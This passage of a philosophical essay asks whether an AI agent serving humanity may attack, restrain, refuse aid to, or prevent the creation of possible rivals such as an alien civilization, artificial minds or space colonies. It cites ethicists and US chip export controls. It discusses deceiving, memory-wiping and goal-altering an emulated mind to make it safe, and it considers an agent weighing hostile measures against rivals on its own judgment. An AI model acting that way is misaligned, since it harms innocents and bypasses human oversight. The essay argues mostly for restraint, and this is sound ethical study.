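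Scheffler replied in a later essay that the two $10,000 losses are not equal. A murderer's inheritance comes with guilt, fear and the risk of prison, so an ordinary person loses little or nothing by giving it up. These deterrents are a poor safeguard against a powerful agent, which might feel no guilt and have nobody to fear. Scheffler also pointed out that a world where people routinely killed for gain would be far worse than one where they kept their money. That is true, but the harm comes from the general practice, not from any single killing.

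Scheffler's most useful proposal is a "no-harm" prerogative. People may favor their own interests when deciding whether to help, but they may not harm others unless doing so has the best overall result. He suggests that rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than rules requiring people to prevent harm. Critics might say that any good reason for such a prerogative would also forbid harming people for the greater good. Scheffler once found this objection decisive but later rejected it, because ease of teaching is a reason to forbid selfish harm while allowing selfish failures to help, but not a reason to forbid harm that does the most good.

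Under this version, the agent could keep the medical technology but not destroy the Neighbour. It could still impose any restraint that was impartially best, such as a mild technological ceiling. To rule that out, the agent also needs a constraint against harming the innocent that holds even when harm would produce a somewhat better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* similarly concludes that individuals' permissions to favor themselves have unacceptable results unless duties against harming accompany them.

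Partiality might weaken the constraint against killing. Suppose someone may kill an innocent person only to save at least 100 others. On one view, 90 would be enough if the killer's own life were among them. Even that lower threshold would not permit destroying the Neighbour, which would save an expected one human life for every 20 lives it took, a ratio 1,800 times too low. Other philosophers think a person's own interests have no weight against a duty not to kill. Kagan asks why a consideration strong enough to defeat one duty should have no weight against another. Woollard's account suggests one answer, that the permission exists to keep our own things from being at others' disposal and so gives us no authority over theirs.

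An AI agent's position is slightly different. Kamm notes that rules that protect victims because of their moral status seem to bind machines as much as people, whereas arguments based on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. Such an AI would have to observe the constraint, but it could claim the prerogative only on behalf of the humans it serves.

### Ending help, blocking help and taking resources first

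Withdrawing help is hard to classify as killing or letting die because it is an action, but the danger comes from something else. McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) gives examples. Through a misunderstanding, your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to save the people of a remote village. If you phone to stop him, you only let the villagers die. In another case, a man leaps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net beneath him. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the man, but the firefighter merely lets him die if he moves the net to catch five other people.

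McMahan holds that people who withdraw protection merely allow harm if they supplied the protection themselves and it either needs more from them or is not yet working. Otherwise they do harm. Quinn and Bennett instead count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless counts every removal as allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place such removals in a third category, enabling harm, which is harder to justify than allowing harm and easier to justify than doing it.

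Declining to share knowledge (option 7) is allowing harm on all these accounts. Silence leaves the Neighbour no worse off than if humanity had never found it, which is the right comparison. This does not hold if humanity caused the danger. Someone who poisons a teapot and then says nothing harms the person who drinks from it, rather than merely failing to rescue them. Likewise, if a human probe had carried a disease to the Neighbour's planet, the agent would not be free to withhold the cure.

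Whether ending help (option 6) does harm or only allows it depends on the kind of help. If the agent has been pushing asteroids aside one at a time, stopping only allows harm, because the agent supplied the protection and each new asteroid requires more effort. If it has installed a device that needs no attention and is already holding an asteroid off course, removing the device does harm, even though humanity built it. Under McMahan's test, it makes no difference whether anyone has come to rely on the help. But suppose the Neighbour had learned of the deflections and abandoned its own asteroid defences. If the agent then stopped without warning, the Neighbour would be worse off than if humanity had never helped. The agent should at least give the Neighbour notice and enough time to rebuild its defences.

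The artificial minds rely more heavily on humans. If humans generate the minds' electricity day by day, cutting it off only allows them to stop running, at least by McMahan's test. But humans created these minds unable to survive without power, much as parents have children who cannot feed themselves, so they owe the minds more than they owe strangers. If the minds have bought or built their own generators, switching those off is plainly harming them.

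Suppose another civilization is about to send the Neighbour a cure, and the agent intercepts it (option 5). The cure is not the agent's, so the agent is in the position of the enemy who removes someone else's net. On Foot's account, the agent only allows the deaths, but it also interferes with the senders' right to use their own property. Matthew Hanser, who treats preventing a rescue as a separate category, thinks it is worse when the resources do not belong to the person preventing it. On these accounts, blocking help is therefore more serious than declining to give it, although they classify blocking differently. Persuading the senders to keep their cure is milder than intercepting it, because they can ignore the advice.

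Occupying nearby planets (option 4) is harder still to judge, because nobody owns them yet. Timothy Hall argues that the morality of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. John Locke thought that people could take unowned land as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. If humanity settles ten of a thousand habitable planets nearby, the Neighbour won't miss them for a very long time, but if it claims all thousand, the Neighbour will be unable to grow, however peacefully humanity proceeds. The reason for settling is also good evidence of which case this is, because settlers who need a home stop when they have one, while an agent that wants to keep the Neighbour out has a reason to take every planet.

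| Measure | What to compare it with | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Not sharing knowledge | The Neighbour's prospects without humanity | Declining aid |
| Ending help that needs continued effort | Its prospects if humanity had never helped | Declining aid, unless it gave up other protection |
| Removing protection that works by itself | What it has now | Harming |
| Intercepting help from others | What the others would have given it | Harming, or close to it |
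| Settling a few free planets | Its freedom to settle the planets | Neither |
| Settling all of them | Its freedom to settle the planets | Harming |

The choice of comparison can change people's judgements even when the outcome stays the same. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a treatment plan for a disease expected to kill 600. The safe plan was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200, but by only 22% when it was described as 400 dying. An agent that wanted to stop helping the Neighbour could always describe the Neighbour's loss as only the absence of a gain. An agent should therefore settle on the comparison before it knows which answer would suit humanity.

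### American controls on AI chips

Export controls raise the same questions between states. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, which developers need to train AI, and of equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed them by letting officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse. Under its conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users.

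When the United States refuses to sell American chips, it declines aid in roughly the same sense as in the case of the Neighbour, because China can still design and make its own. But Nvidia wants to sell, so the government is restraining a willing supplier, though Nvidia is subject to US law and other Americans might bear the danger. China also maintains that it has a prior claim, and in December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization that the controls broke trade rules. If a state has promised to trade freely, refusing to sell may break that promise.

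The United States has gradually extended the controls to other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced chips could still rent time on them abroad. In May 2026, officials confirmed that sellers also need a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms (Quartz, 2026). On November 16, the government also required licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It said these countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion" and called the change a "logical extension" of the existing rules, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19 and also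 covers re-exports.

The November rule is more than a simple refusal to help, because it also restricts third parties, such as a Malaysian data centre willing to rent its chips to a Chinese firm. But the chips come from American companies, and a seller may attach conditions to a sale. This is like lending a friend your car on condition that a certain cousin never drives it. If the friend accepts the condition beforehand, you have not taken anything from the cousin. It would be different if you imposed the condition after your friend had bought the car.

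Stopping foreign firms from selling their own products is closer to option 5. The 2022 controls also covered some chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. The United States urged the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and both did so in 2023. These machines are largely the work of Dutch and Japanese engineers, although some contain American parts. If a government persuades its allies that the danger is real, they make the decision themselves, but if it threatens to punish them for selling, it is blocking other countries' help and needs a stronger justification.

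That justification may be easier to find for China than for the Neighbour. China already has nuclear weapons and a large modern army, and American officials point to present military uses of the chips. The Neighbour has no military plans against anyone. The fact that a state may control its own exports therefore does not show that the agent may intercept another civilization's gifts.

### Whether humanity owes the Neighbour help

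The permission to decline aid has limits if the Neighbour has a claim to be helped. John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that well-ordered peoples, whose institutions are just or at least decent, must assist "burdened societies". Such societies are not aggressive but lack the traditions, skills or resources to govern themselves decently. The duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs. Rawls did not think richer peoples had to keep giving until everyone was equally wealthy, since a society can be well-ordered and poor.

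A civilization growing faster than humanity is probably not burdened in this sense, so Rawls's duty would not require the agent to share advanced technology with it. If the Neighbour's institutions were collapsing, the duty might apply, although Rawls was writing about peoples who share a planet. Rawls believed that well-ordered peoples have little reason to fight each other, so helping the Neighbour improve its institutions might make it less dangerous to humanity, even if it also became stronger.

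Rescue from disaster is a more serious test. In Peter Singer's example, you pass a child drowning in a pond and would only have to dirty your clothes to save them. Nearly everyone agrees that you must. Many philosophers think this duty differs from a general duty to do good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many believe you should stop for the child even if you were on your way to make an urgent donation that would save two lives. Singer's critics say this is partly because the child is close by and nobody else can help. The Neighbour is far away, but if only the agent knows that an asteroid is approaching it, nobody else can help it either.

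Suppose the asteroid would kill all ten billion of the Neighbour's people. If the agent deflects it, humanity still faces the 5% danger that the asteroid would have removed. The populations are equal, so in effect each human would run a risk of at most 5% to save one person's life. Many people think nobody has to accept a 5% risk of death for a stranger. On some views, a person may refuse a very large sacrifice unless others would gain at least 20 or 30 times what the person would lose, and here the ratio is 20. It is therefore not absurd to think the agent may let the asteroid strike, if the danger is really 5% and nothing can reduce it.

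But the agent would have up to 200 years to reduce the danger. If treaties and better defences brought it down to 1%, the rescue would save 100 lives for every expected human death, and I see no plausible case for permitting the agent to refuse.

 

The scale of such a disaster also gives a reason to doubt the doctrine of doing and allowing. McMahan, who did much to refine the distinction, found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life. Ten billion people die whether the agent sends the asteroid or lets it hit. Even those who accept the distinction should want a much better reason for letting it hit than a danger that humanity might remove in other ways.

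Fear of rivalry justifies withholding some kinds of help more easily than others. Suppose a rocket design would save a million of the Neighbour's people but add half a percentage point to the danger. The expected loss is 50 million human lives, so even an impartial agent would withhold the design. If a vaccine would save 500 million people and add a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be one million human lives, and the agent could refuse to share it only by valuing a human life 500 times as much as one of the Neighbour's. The agent can often separate the two kinds of help, for instance by supplying the vaccine without the science behind it.

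### Hardin's lifeboat

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known argument that helping others can be a mistake even in an emergency. In *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974) he compared rich countries to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for ten more, surrounded by 100 swimmers. Taking everyone in would sink the boat, while taking ten would use up its margin of safety and force the passengers to choose which ten. Hardin thought they should admit nobody. He also argued that food aid lets poor populations grow until the next famine is larger than the last.

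His forecast has not come true. Since 1974 the world's population has doubled to more than eight billion, while famines have killed far fewer people than they did in the middle of the twentieth century. The average number of births per woman has fallen from more than four to fewer than two and a half. William Murdoch and Allan Oaten predicted something like this decline in their 1975 reply, arguing that birth rates fall as poor people become healthier and more secure. Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people often starve because they can no longer afford food, even when there is enough of it.

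Onora O'Neill attacked the comparison in *Lifeboat Earth* (1975). She argued that if a boat has enough supplies for everyone aboard, passengers who keep food from the others kill them rather than merely let them die. Her argument is strongest when the parties already share a planet and an economy, as humans and the artificial minds do. It is weaker against an agent that has never dealt with a distant Neighbour.

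Only a conditional claim survives from Hardin's argument: if helping someone really would sink the boat, nobody has to help. The fear about the Neighbour is that a rescued swimmer might one day attack the crew, not that the boat lacks room, and the chance of such an attack is at most 5%. A crew that left every swimmer to drown because one in 20 might turn violent would be hard to defend, particularly if it could search them for weapons.

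### Refusing in order to keep a rival weak

Two agents might withhold the same technology for different reasons, one to avoid adding to a danger and the other in the hope that the Neighbour will stay poor and sick. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, hold that a bad intention does not by itself make an act impermissible, though it may reflect badly on the person. On that view, if one agent may refuse, so may the other, but only the one that wishes the Neighbour harm deserves criticism for its motives.

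Quinn's account gives intention a larger role. He imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, because the train is serving his purposes. If he failed to stop it for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only be letting the person die. An agent that lets an asteroid strike because it wants the Neighbour gone is like the passenger who wants the train to continue, because the asteroid serves its purposes.

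This suggests testing whether the agent would object if someone else helped. An agent that withholds its vaccine because it fears misuse of the science should be glad if a third civilization provides one without that risk. If it would rather intercept that vaccine, it wants the Neighbour's people to remain ill, and its refusal was part of a plan to suppress them.

Wanting a rival to lack something is not always sinister. An agent that keeps a weapon design secret wants the Neighbour to lack the weapon, but nobody suffers from lacking it. But if an agent lets a plague spread so that the Neighbour will have fewer soldiers, it is using the deaths to make humanity safer. A permission to decline aid can cover keeping the design secret far more easily than letting the plague spread.

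### Whether refusal creates the hostility it fears

Refusing to help a possible rival may be permissible but still unwise. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon became an oil embargo. Japan had been buying about 80% of its oil from America. The United States had no obligation to supply a country waging a war of conquest in China, but the embargo left Japan's leaders to choose between giving up their conquests and seizing oil elsewhere before their reserves ran out. They attacked in December. The embargo had made an early war more attractive to leaders who already had ambitions of conquest.

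Withholding technology can also speed up the development it is meant to slow. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the chip controls had failed because they spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He had an interest in selling to China, and nobody can observe how quickly Chinese chipmakers would have advanced without the controls. Still, a buyer who can no longer rely on a supplier has a stronger reason to replace it.

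The agent can include this effect in its estimate. Suppose the 5% danger consists of a 50% chance that the Neighbour will become able to destroy humanity and a 10% chance that it would then be willing to. If refusing help lowers the first chance from 50% to 40%, the danger falls to 4%. But if the Neighbour learns of the refusal and resents it, the second chance might rise. If it rises above 12.5%, refusing leaves humanity in more danger than helping would.

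The Neighbour can't resent a refusal by a civilization it has never heard of, but it may find out later. It might then accept that strangers had kept their weapon designs secret, since it would have done the same. It would be less likely to forgive them for letting an asteroid kill its people. The artificial minds already know that humans exist and can see which requests humans turn down, so the agent would do better to explain each refusal to them, limit it to what is dangerous, and say what would change its answer.

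## Preventing possible rivals from coming into existence

An agent can attack, restrain or refuse to help only a rival that already exists. In the second variant of the Neighbour case, the rival does not exist yet, but the agent foresees that a settlement of altered humans or a design for artificial minds will produce it. If the agent stops the settlement or shelves the design, nobody dies and no existing civilization loses its chance to grow. The main objection to attacking the Neighbour, that its ten billion members are innocent, therefore does not seem to apply. But prevention may still deprive the world of something valuable, and it nearly always restricts existing people, because somebody wanted to found the settlement or run the design.

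### Not creating compared with killing

On one view, an act wrongs someone only if it has a victim. A person killed in an attack loses their life, but if nobody ever runs the design for the artificial minds, no such mind exists to lose anything or complain. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this view in 1973 by saying that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

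On this view, future people can still have claims. Someone who buries a bomb that goes off in 150 years wrongs the people it kills, even though they were not alive when he buried it. The humans a rival might one day kill count in the same way, but the rival's own members do not count if they never exist. With a 5% danger, creating the rival would mean an expected loss of 500 million human lives, while not creating it would mean no loss. Even a one-in-a-million danger would be reason enough not to create the rival, if creating it brought humans no benefit.

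One objection is that a world without these minds may contain far less good. *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (Conklin, 2023) contrasts two positions. On a view like Kant's, we have duties to rational beings who exist or will exist, but probably no duty to create more of them. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible, whoever enjoys it, may have a duty to create happy beings.

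Suppose failing to create a happy life is *v* times as bad as killing someone, where *v* is between 0 and 1. Preventing ten billion happy lives is then worse than 500 million expected deaths if *v* is above 0.05. If *v* is 1, preventing the rival is as bad as destroying it. Philosophers disagree much more about *v* than about whether killing is wrong.

The loss is smaller if the agent can create someone else instead. No particular possible being has a claim to exist, so the agent could run just as many happy minds of a safer design. It could also wait a century for better evidence. Extra lives are also not always good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it reduces, though this estimate doesn't count happiness.

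An agent that gives no weight to the lives rivals would have had if they had come into existence must also give no weight to human lives that never come into existence. It therefore can't justify preventing rivals by appealing to humanity's vast future.

Another objection concerns things that already exist and would become persons if nobody interfered, such as embryos. The philosopher Don Marquis argued in 1989 that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that a human fetus already has such a future. Michael Tooley had argued the opposite in 1972. He imagined a chemical that would give a kitten a human mind, and thought nobody would be obliged to inject a kitten with it. He also argued that if someone did, neutralizing the chemical before it took effect would be no worse than never injecting the kitten.

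Even if Marquis is right, his argument protects few possible rivals. A fetus would itself have the valuable future he describes, but a microbe will never become intelligent, although its distant descendants might. A half-trained artificial mind is a harder case, because it may be the same mind that would have had a valuable future if its training had continued.

### Not building powerful artificial minds

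Powerful artificial minds are the easiest rivals to prevent, because someone has to build them. Mohseni's model gives humans a self-interested reason to halt AI's advance, and Conklin offers a moral one. Conklin's reason concerns what Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call superbeneficiaries, beings whose interests matter more than those of humans in quality or quantity. An AI might feel pleasure more intensely than any human, or run so fast that it fits years of experience into a day. A population of copies might also matter more than humanity because it has more members.

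Superbeneficiaries could be rivals without being hostile. If they got a thousand times as much well-being as humans from the same amount of electricity, a utilitarian would give the electricity to them. Humans might even have a duty to keep creating more of them.

Conklin thinks other duties would override a duty to create superbeneficiaries. She adapts the argument that people should have fewer children because of climate change. Computers need rare materials, wear out quickly and damage the environment, and floods and fires can destroy them. If humans kept creating superbeneficiaries, the result could be ruinous for both humans and the AIs.

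A defender of creation can reply that this is a reason to limit the number of superbeneficiaries rather than create none. The argument about humans that Conklin adapts is only for a smaller population, perhaps temporarily, and a few superbeneficiaries might produce enormous happiness with modest resources. Conklin answers that even a stable population would eventually run out of materials because recycling is inefficient. But recycling may improve, so her argument supports a delay better than a permanent ban. It also doesn't support the agent's fear of attack, since the dangers she describes are environmental.

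In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) defend a presumption against creating such minds, for the minds' own sake. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. To make her safe, a company deceives her, erases her memories, alters her goals and deletes unsatisfactory versions of her, over billions of years of her subjective time. Bradley and Saad identify ways this wrongs her and doubt that giving her pleasures afterwards would make up for it.

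A developer could object that someone less careful will build the minds anyway. Bradley and Saad point out that if every developer reasons this way, together they create the race each of them fears. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, but it is less persuasive to a developer who has tried to get one and failed.

### Banning alterations that could produce a separate species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) propose a treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They fear that altered people, or "posthumans", would come to regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first. The treaty would solve this case of Schelling's problem of mutual fear by preventing posthumans from being created.

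The treaty Annas and colleagues propose would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo. It is only preventive, since it would not authorize anyone to harm altered people who had already been born. They also want to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to alter the species must first persuade the public to change the law.

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that the tallest 90% of people could already band together and kill or enslave the shortest 10%. Laws and institutions prevent this, and they work even though citizens differ greatly in ability. Bostrom also expects a continuum from slightly to heavily altered people rather than two opposing camps.

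Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, doubts that a separate species could arise. Two randomly chosen humans differ in about three million letters of DNA, while a human and a Neanderthal differ in about three times as many. She thinks parents choosing improvements for their children are very unlikely to raise the difference between two humans to even six million letters. Different parents would also choose different improvements, such as musical talent or strength. To become a separate species, a group would also have to stop having children with other humans, which she thinks would take a totalitarian government.

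This is good evidence against a new species but weaker evidence against a massacre, because humans have often massacred other humans. Kornienko herself notes that the public might treat altered people as a separate group whatever biologists said. She points out that mathematicians and professional athletes have not formed supremacist movements, but these groups do not pass their abilities on to a closed community of descendants.

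The danger could justify a much narrower ban than the treaty's. Kornienko describes changes that would stop altered and unaltered people from having children together, for instance by preventing sperm from recognizing eggs. Such changes don't seem to benefit the child, so a government could forbid them with almost no downside. The treaty would forbid every inheritable alteration, including one that only prevented a disease.

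Bostrom would be stricter about a being capable of taking over the planet. He thinks its creator must ensure that it has humane inclinations, and that anyone launching a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative. A 5% risk of human extinction would be very hard to defend under that standard.

### Not founding colonies that could turn hostile

Space colonies could become rivals even if their founders were loyal to Earth. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that humanity should give up plans to colonize the solar system. His earlier *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016) describes the result of colonization as a "solar archipelago" of independent worlds, with Earth at a disadvantage. The settlers would probably change biologically, perhaps quickly, and so become several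 intelligent species with very advanced technology.

The technology needed to live throughout the solar system could do far more damage than nuclear weapons. Settlers who could move asteroids for mining could also aim them at Earth. Deudney expects Earth to respond by uniting under a rigid, heavily armed government. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* describes his further worry that Earth could not stop distant colonies from building a dangerous AI. He therefore compares cheaper space travel to cheaper uranium enrichment. His ban need not last forever. The Space Review mentions a delay of several centuries, during which humans might improve their habits.

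Colonies could also save humanity if Earth suffered a disaster. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that with enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive, though it accepts that settling space might create worse dangers than the existing ones. Natural disasters are a poor reason to hurry. Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, cites a traditional estimate of about one in 100 million a year for an asteroid impact that would wipe out humanity, and puts the risk from the largest volcanic eruptions at about twice that. The combined risk would be roughly one in 100,000 over 300 years.

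Wars and engineered diseases are more urgent reasons to want a refuge. But a colony is a reliable refuge only if it can survive without Earth, and a colony that doesn't need Earth has less reason to stay on good terms with it.

Ćirković responds to Phil Torres, who argues in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* that colonization could make human annihilation more likely. Ćirković objects that if diversity leads to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth. Like Korhonen, he doubts that interstellar war would be worthwhile, and he expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage. He adds that if humans don't colonize space, other civilizations may do so instead.

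These replies weaken Deudney's argument less than Torres's, because Deudney's fear depends on colonies having independence and powerful weapons as well as diversity, and his colonies would be in the solar system, where the distances are much smaller. Britain's history with its former American colonies is somewhat encouraging, since the two fought for only about 11 years in four centuries, but neither side could have exterminated the other. Earth could also include settlers in a common government from the start, although Deudney thinks such a federation would be impractical. His case for waiting is strong if the alternative is a rush of independent colonies, but weaker if settlers and Earth have already agreed on limits and inspections.

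### Sterilizing a planet with simple life

If the agent found a planet inhabited only by microbes, it could sterilize the planet without hurting anything that can feel, and no intelligent civilization would ever arise there to threaten humanity. Unlike leaving a design unbuilt, this would destroy something that already exists.

An agent can't justify destroying microbial life on another planet as necessary to prevent a future rival. On Earth, more than three billion years separated the first microbes from humans. If evolution elsewhere took as long, the agent could inspect the planet every million years and have 3,000 opportunities to change its mind. Destroying the microbes would also destroy evidence about how life begins that might exist nowhere else.

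The case is a useful test of Narveson's view. A visitor who sterilized Earth three billion years ago would have wronged no human, since none would ever have existed. Anyone who thinks the visitor would still have done something terrible must give some weight to lost value, and so must count the civilization that the microbes might produce. If the planet already has animals that can suffer, sterilizing it also kills beings with interests of their own, whom the argument about possible beings does not cover.

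### Where prevention becomes suppression

It makes more sense to say that suppression begins when a being acquires interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, than when the process that will produce it gets under way. Once the being has interests, the agent is interfering with someone. Before then, nobody has anything to lose, so it is hard to see why stopping the process should wrong the rival more than never starting it. Physical existence is not enough either, since a stored design and a microbe both exist.

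An agent can harm minds before they exist if the process that creates them is going to finish. For example, sabotaging a design so that the resulting minds will live in pain harms those minds. An agent that wants to prevent a rival must therefore stop the process rather than just damage it.

Interests may also appear gradually, and outsiders may be unable to tell when. Bradley and Saad would give moral consideration to any system with a non-negligible chance of having interests. Emma's training shows how long the uncertainty could last. At first her processing is so disordered that she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years she has something like dreams, and she thinks coherently only after about another million.

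| What the agent stops or deletes | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A design that nobody has run | Prevents a being from existing |
| A half-trained mind without coherent thoughts | Probably prevents one, but may harm one |
| A half-trained mind with dreamlike experiences | Harms a being and perhaps kills it |
| The only copy of a paused mind | Kills it |
| An unused backup of a mind that is still running | Removes its protection against loss |
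| A copy that has lived separately | Kills it, or comes close |

A paused mind resembles a person under anaesthetic. It feels nothing now, but it has a past and may have plans it could resume. If the agent never restarts it, the mind loses nearly as much as it would if it were deleted, except that someone could still reverse the decision.

Copies are harder to judge. Deleting a copy that has run for one second may destroy only a second of experience, provided that the original carries on and that survival depends on memory and character. After a year, the copy has relationships and memories that the original lacks. Bradley and Saad treat Emma's deleted copies as distinct persons. They also warn that backups may not help much, because someone has to decide when to make them and ensure that nobody eventually destroys them too.

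An agent that creates dangerous minds to see how they turn out can't treat deleting them as ordinary prevention. Bradley and Saad deny that Emma's makers could claim self-defence, because they knowingly created the danger. The agent should therefore decide before training starts whether the danger is acceptable, while it can still stop without killing anyone.

Humanity might instead create minds that never want to compete. Emma's makers impair her ability to seek power and make her averse to copying herself or examining her own values. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful stunting, because the limits do not benefit her. This objection is most convincing when the makers change a mind that already wanted something else. Such a change resembles the technological ceiling in option 3, except that the limit is inside the mind.

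Makers who build a mind that never wanted power have not taken anything from an earlier version of it. The mind may also not have missed out on a better life, since a more ambitious mind would have been someone else. I think creating it can be permissible if its life is good and it can refuse mistreatment. Its makers would wrong it if they used its contentment to exploit it, or if they removed the abilities it would need to notice mistreatment and object.

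### What restrictions cost would-be creators

Preventing possible rivals from coming into existence may wrong the people who are stopped from creating them, even when it wrongs no possible rival. The fertility doctor Severino Antinori wanted to use cloning to help men who produce no sperm. Annas and colleagues answer that a clone of a sterile man would be sterile too, and that the experiment would endanger women and children. Both are good reasons to forbid cloning while it is unsafe, but the men may still lose something under a ban.

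How much a ban on gene editing would harm prospective parents depends on their alternatives. If two parents each carry one copy of the same lethal recessive gene, each pregnancy has a 25% chance of producing a child with the disease. They can often test embryos and choose a healthy one, so a ban usually leaves them another way to have a healthy child. A couple whose embryos would all inherit a disease has no such option and would sacrifice far more for everyone else's safety. Bostrom thinks a liberal democracy should normally restrict reproductive freedom only when someone is abusing it to harm another person. A small chance that somebody's distant descendants will turn hostile hardly meets that standard.

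A ban on settlement denies would-be settlers a way of life they have chosen, and a ban on powerful AI could deprive patients of treatments the AI might have discovered. Whoever imposes these losses should choose the narrowest restriction that removes the danger, set an end date for it and help the people who lose most.

Restrictions on having children at all are far more serious. Conklin cites India's mass sterilization programme in the 1970s and China's one-child policy as affronts to women's reproductive autonomy. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, measures to prevent births within a group can amount to genocide if their purpose is to destroy the group. An agent that secretly made the Neighbour's people infertile would kill none of them, but it would deprive ten billion existing people of the chance to have children, and their civilization would end when the last of them died.

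## What acting on humanity's behalf adds

An agent that serves humanity is a representative, and representatives often do things that would be wrong for anyone else, as when soldiers kill strangers or governments lock people up. If serving humanity changed the rules in the same way, the agent might be free to suppress the Neighbour even if humans were not. Or it might have less freedom than a human would, because it takes risks with other people's lives.

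### What a representative may do

The main argument against special permissions is that a representative gets its rights from whoever it represents, and nobody can hand over a right they never had. John Locke used this idea in 1689 to limit the power of governments. He argued that nobody can give a legislature arbitrary power over another person's life or property, because nobody has that power to begin with. Likewise, if humans may not destroy the Neighbour, they can't make its destruction permissible by having an AI do it for them.

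The number of people the agent represents makes no difference. Suppose each human may count their own life as worth five strangers' lives. An agent acting for all ten billion may then count each human life five times. The agent can't add these permissions together, because each covers only one person's life. Destroying the Neighbour would still require a weight above 20 on the weighted count.

The case of soldiers, an apparent counterexample, does not help the agent. The law lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers, and on the traditional view, soldiers on both sides are morally permitted to do so whether or not their side's cause is just. McMahan rejects that view, but even if it is correct, it does not allow soldiers to target civilians, and the Neighbour's soldiers, if it has any, are not at war with humanity.

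A trustee's role mostly adds duties. Someone who manages an orphan's money must not give it to charity, however generous they are with their own, and the role doesn't permit them to rob a bank to make the orphan richer. A person may admirably run a 5% risk of death to save a stranger. If the agent took that risk on humanity's behalf, it would impose it on billions of people who never agreed to it, many of them children. So where humans may refuse to help outsiders, the agent may have to refuse, but its role doesn't give it any new permission to harm them.

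Governments are a harder case because they may imprison thieves, while a citizen who locked a thief in a cellar would be guilty of kidnapping. Locke thought that everyone originally had a right to punish wrongdoers, and that citizens had transferred it to the government. Others think a government's authority depends on fair courts and elections. The agent has no authority over the Neighbour on either account, because the Neighbour has done nothing wrong and has no vote or chance to defend itself in court.

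Walzer comes closest to defending a special permission. He thinks individuals may not kill innocent bystanders even to save themselves, but communities seem to have larger prerogatives in a supreme emergency. He admits he is not sure how to explain the difference. Even if he is right, the larger prerogative belongs to the community, and its leaders only exercise it. Humanity's agent could exercise it too, but the danger from the Neighbour is too distant to count as a supreme emergency.

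### Whether a machine can favor humans

Scheffler's prerogative rests on people's attachment to their own lives and projects, and an AI may have neither. If it does have them, they give it a reason to favor itself, not humanity.

The agent could instead exercise the permission on humans' behalf, as a guardian claims an inheritance for a child. This works better for refusing help than for doing harm. If humans may keep their knowledge to themselves, they may also employ an agent to keep it for them. But suppose the wind is blowing an innocent man towards you, and you will die unless you kill him first. Some philosophers think you may kill him because you have a special stake in your own survival. A passer-by has no such stake and would be choosing between two innocent people. A hired bodyguard is somewhere in between, and it is unclear whether a contract can give him that stake.

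Partiality can also come from a relationship. If you can save either your brother or two strangers from drowning, many people think you may save your brother. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, ask whether belonging to the same species could justify similar partiality. Belonging to the same race or sex does not, so they look for a relationship that is valuable in itself. Their best candidate is humans' shared history of developing the abilities that set them apart from other animals.

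They test the idea by imagining a burning building. If one room contains a permanently unconscious human and another contains a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person, they believe you must save the extraterrestrial. If both are persons, you may perhaps save the human. On this account, partiality for humanity is weak and applies only after you meet your stricter duties to persons of other species. It might break a tie between a human and a member of the Neighbour, but it is much weaker than a weight of 20.

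An AI has no part in humanity's biological history, though one that learned from human writing might have some claim to humanity's cultural history. The artificial minds on Earth might have the same claim. If shared history is what justifies partiality, there is less reason to favor humans over those minds than over a distant civilization.

### Williams and his critics

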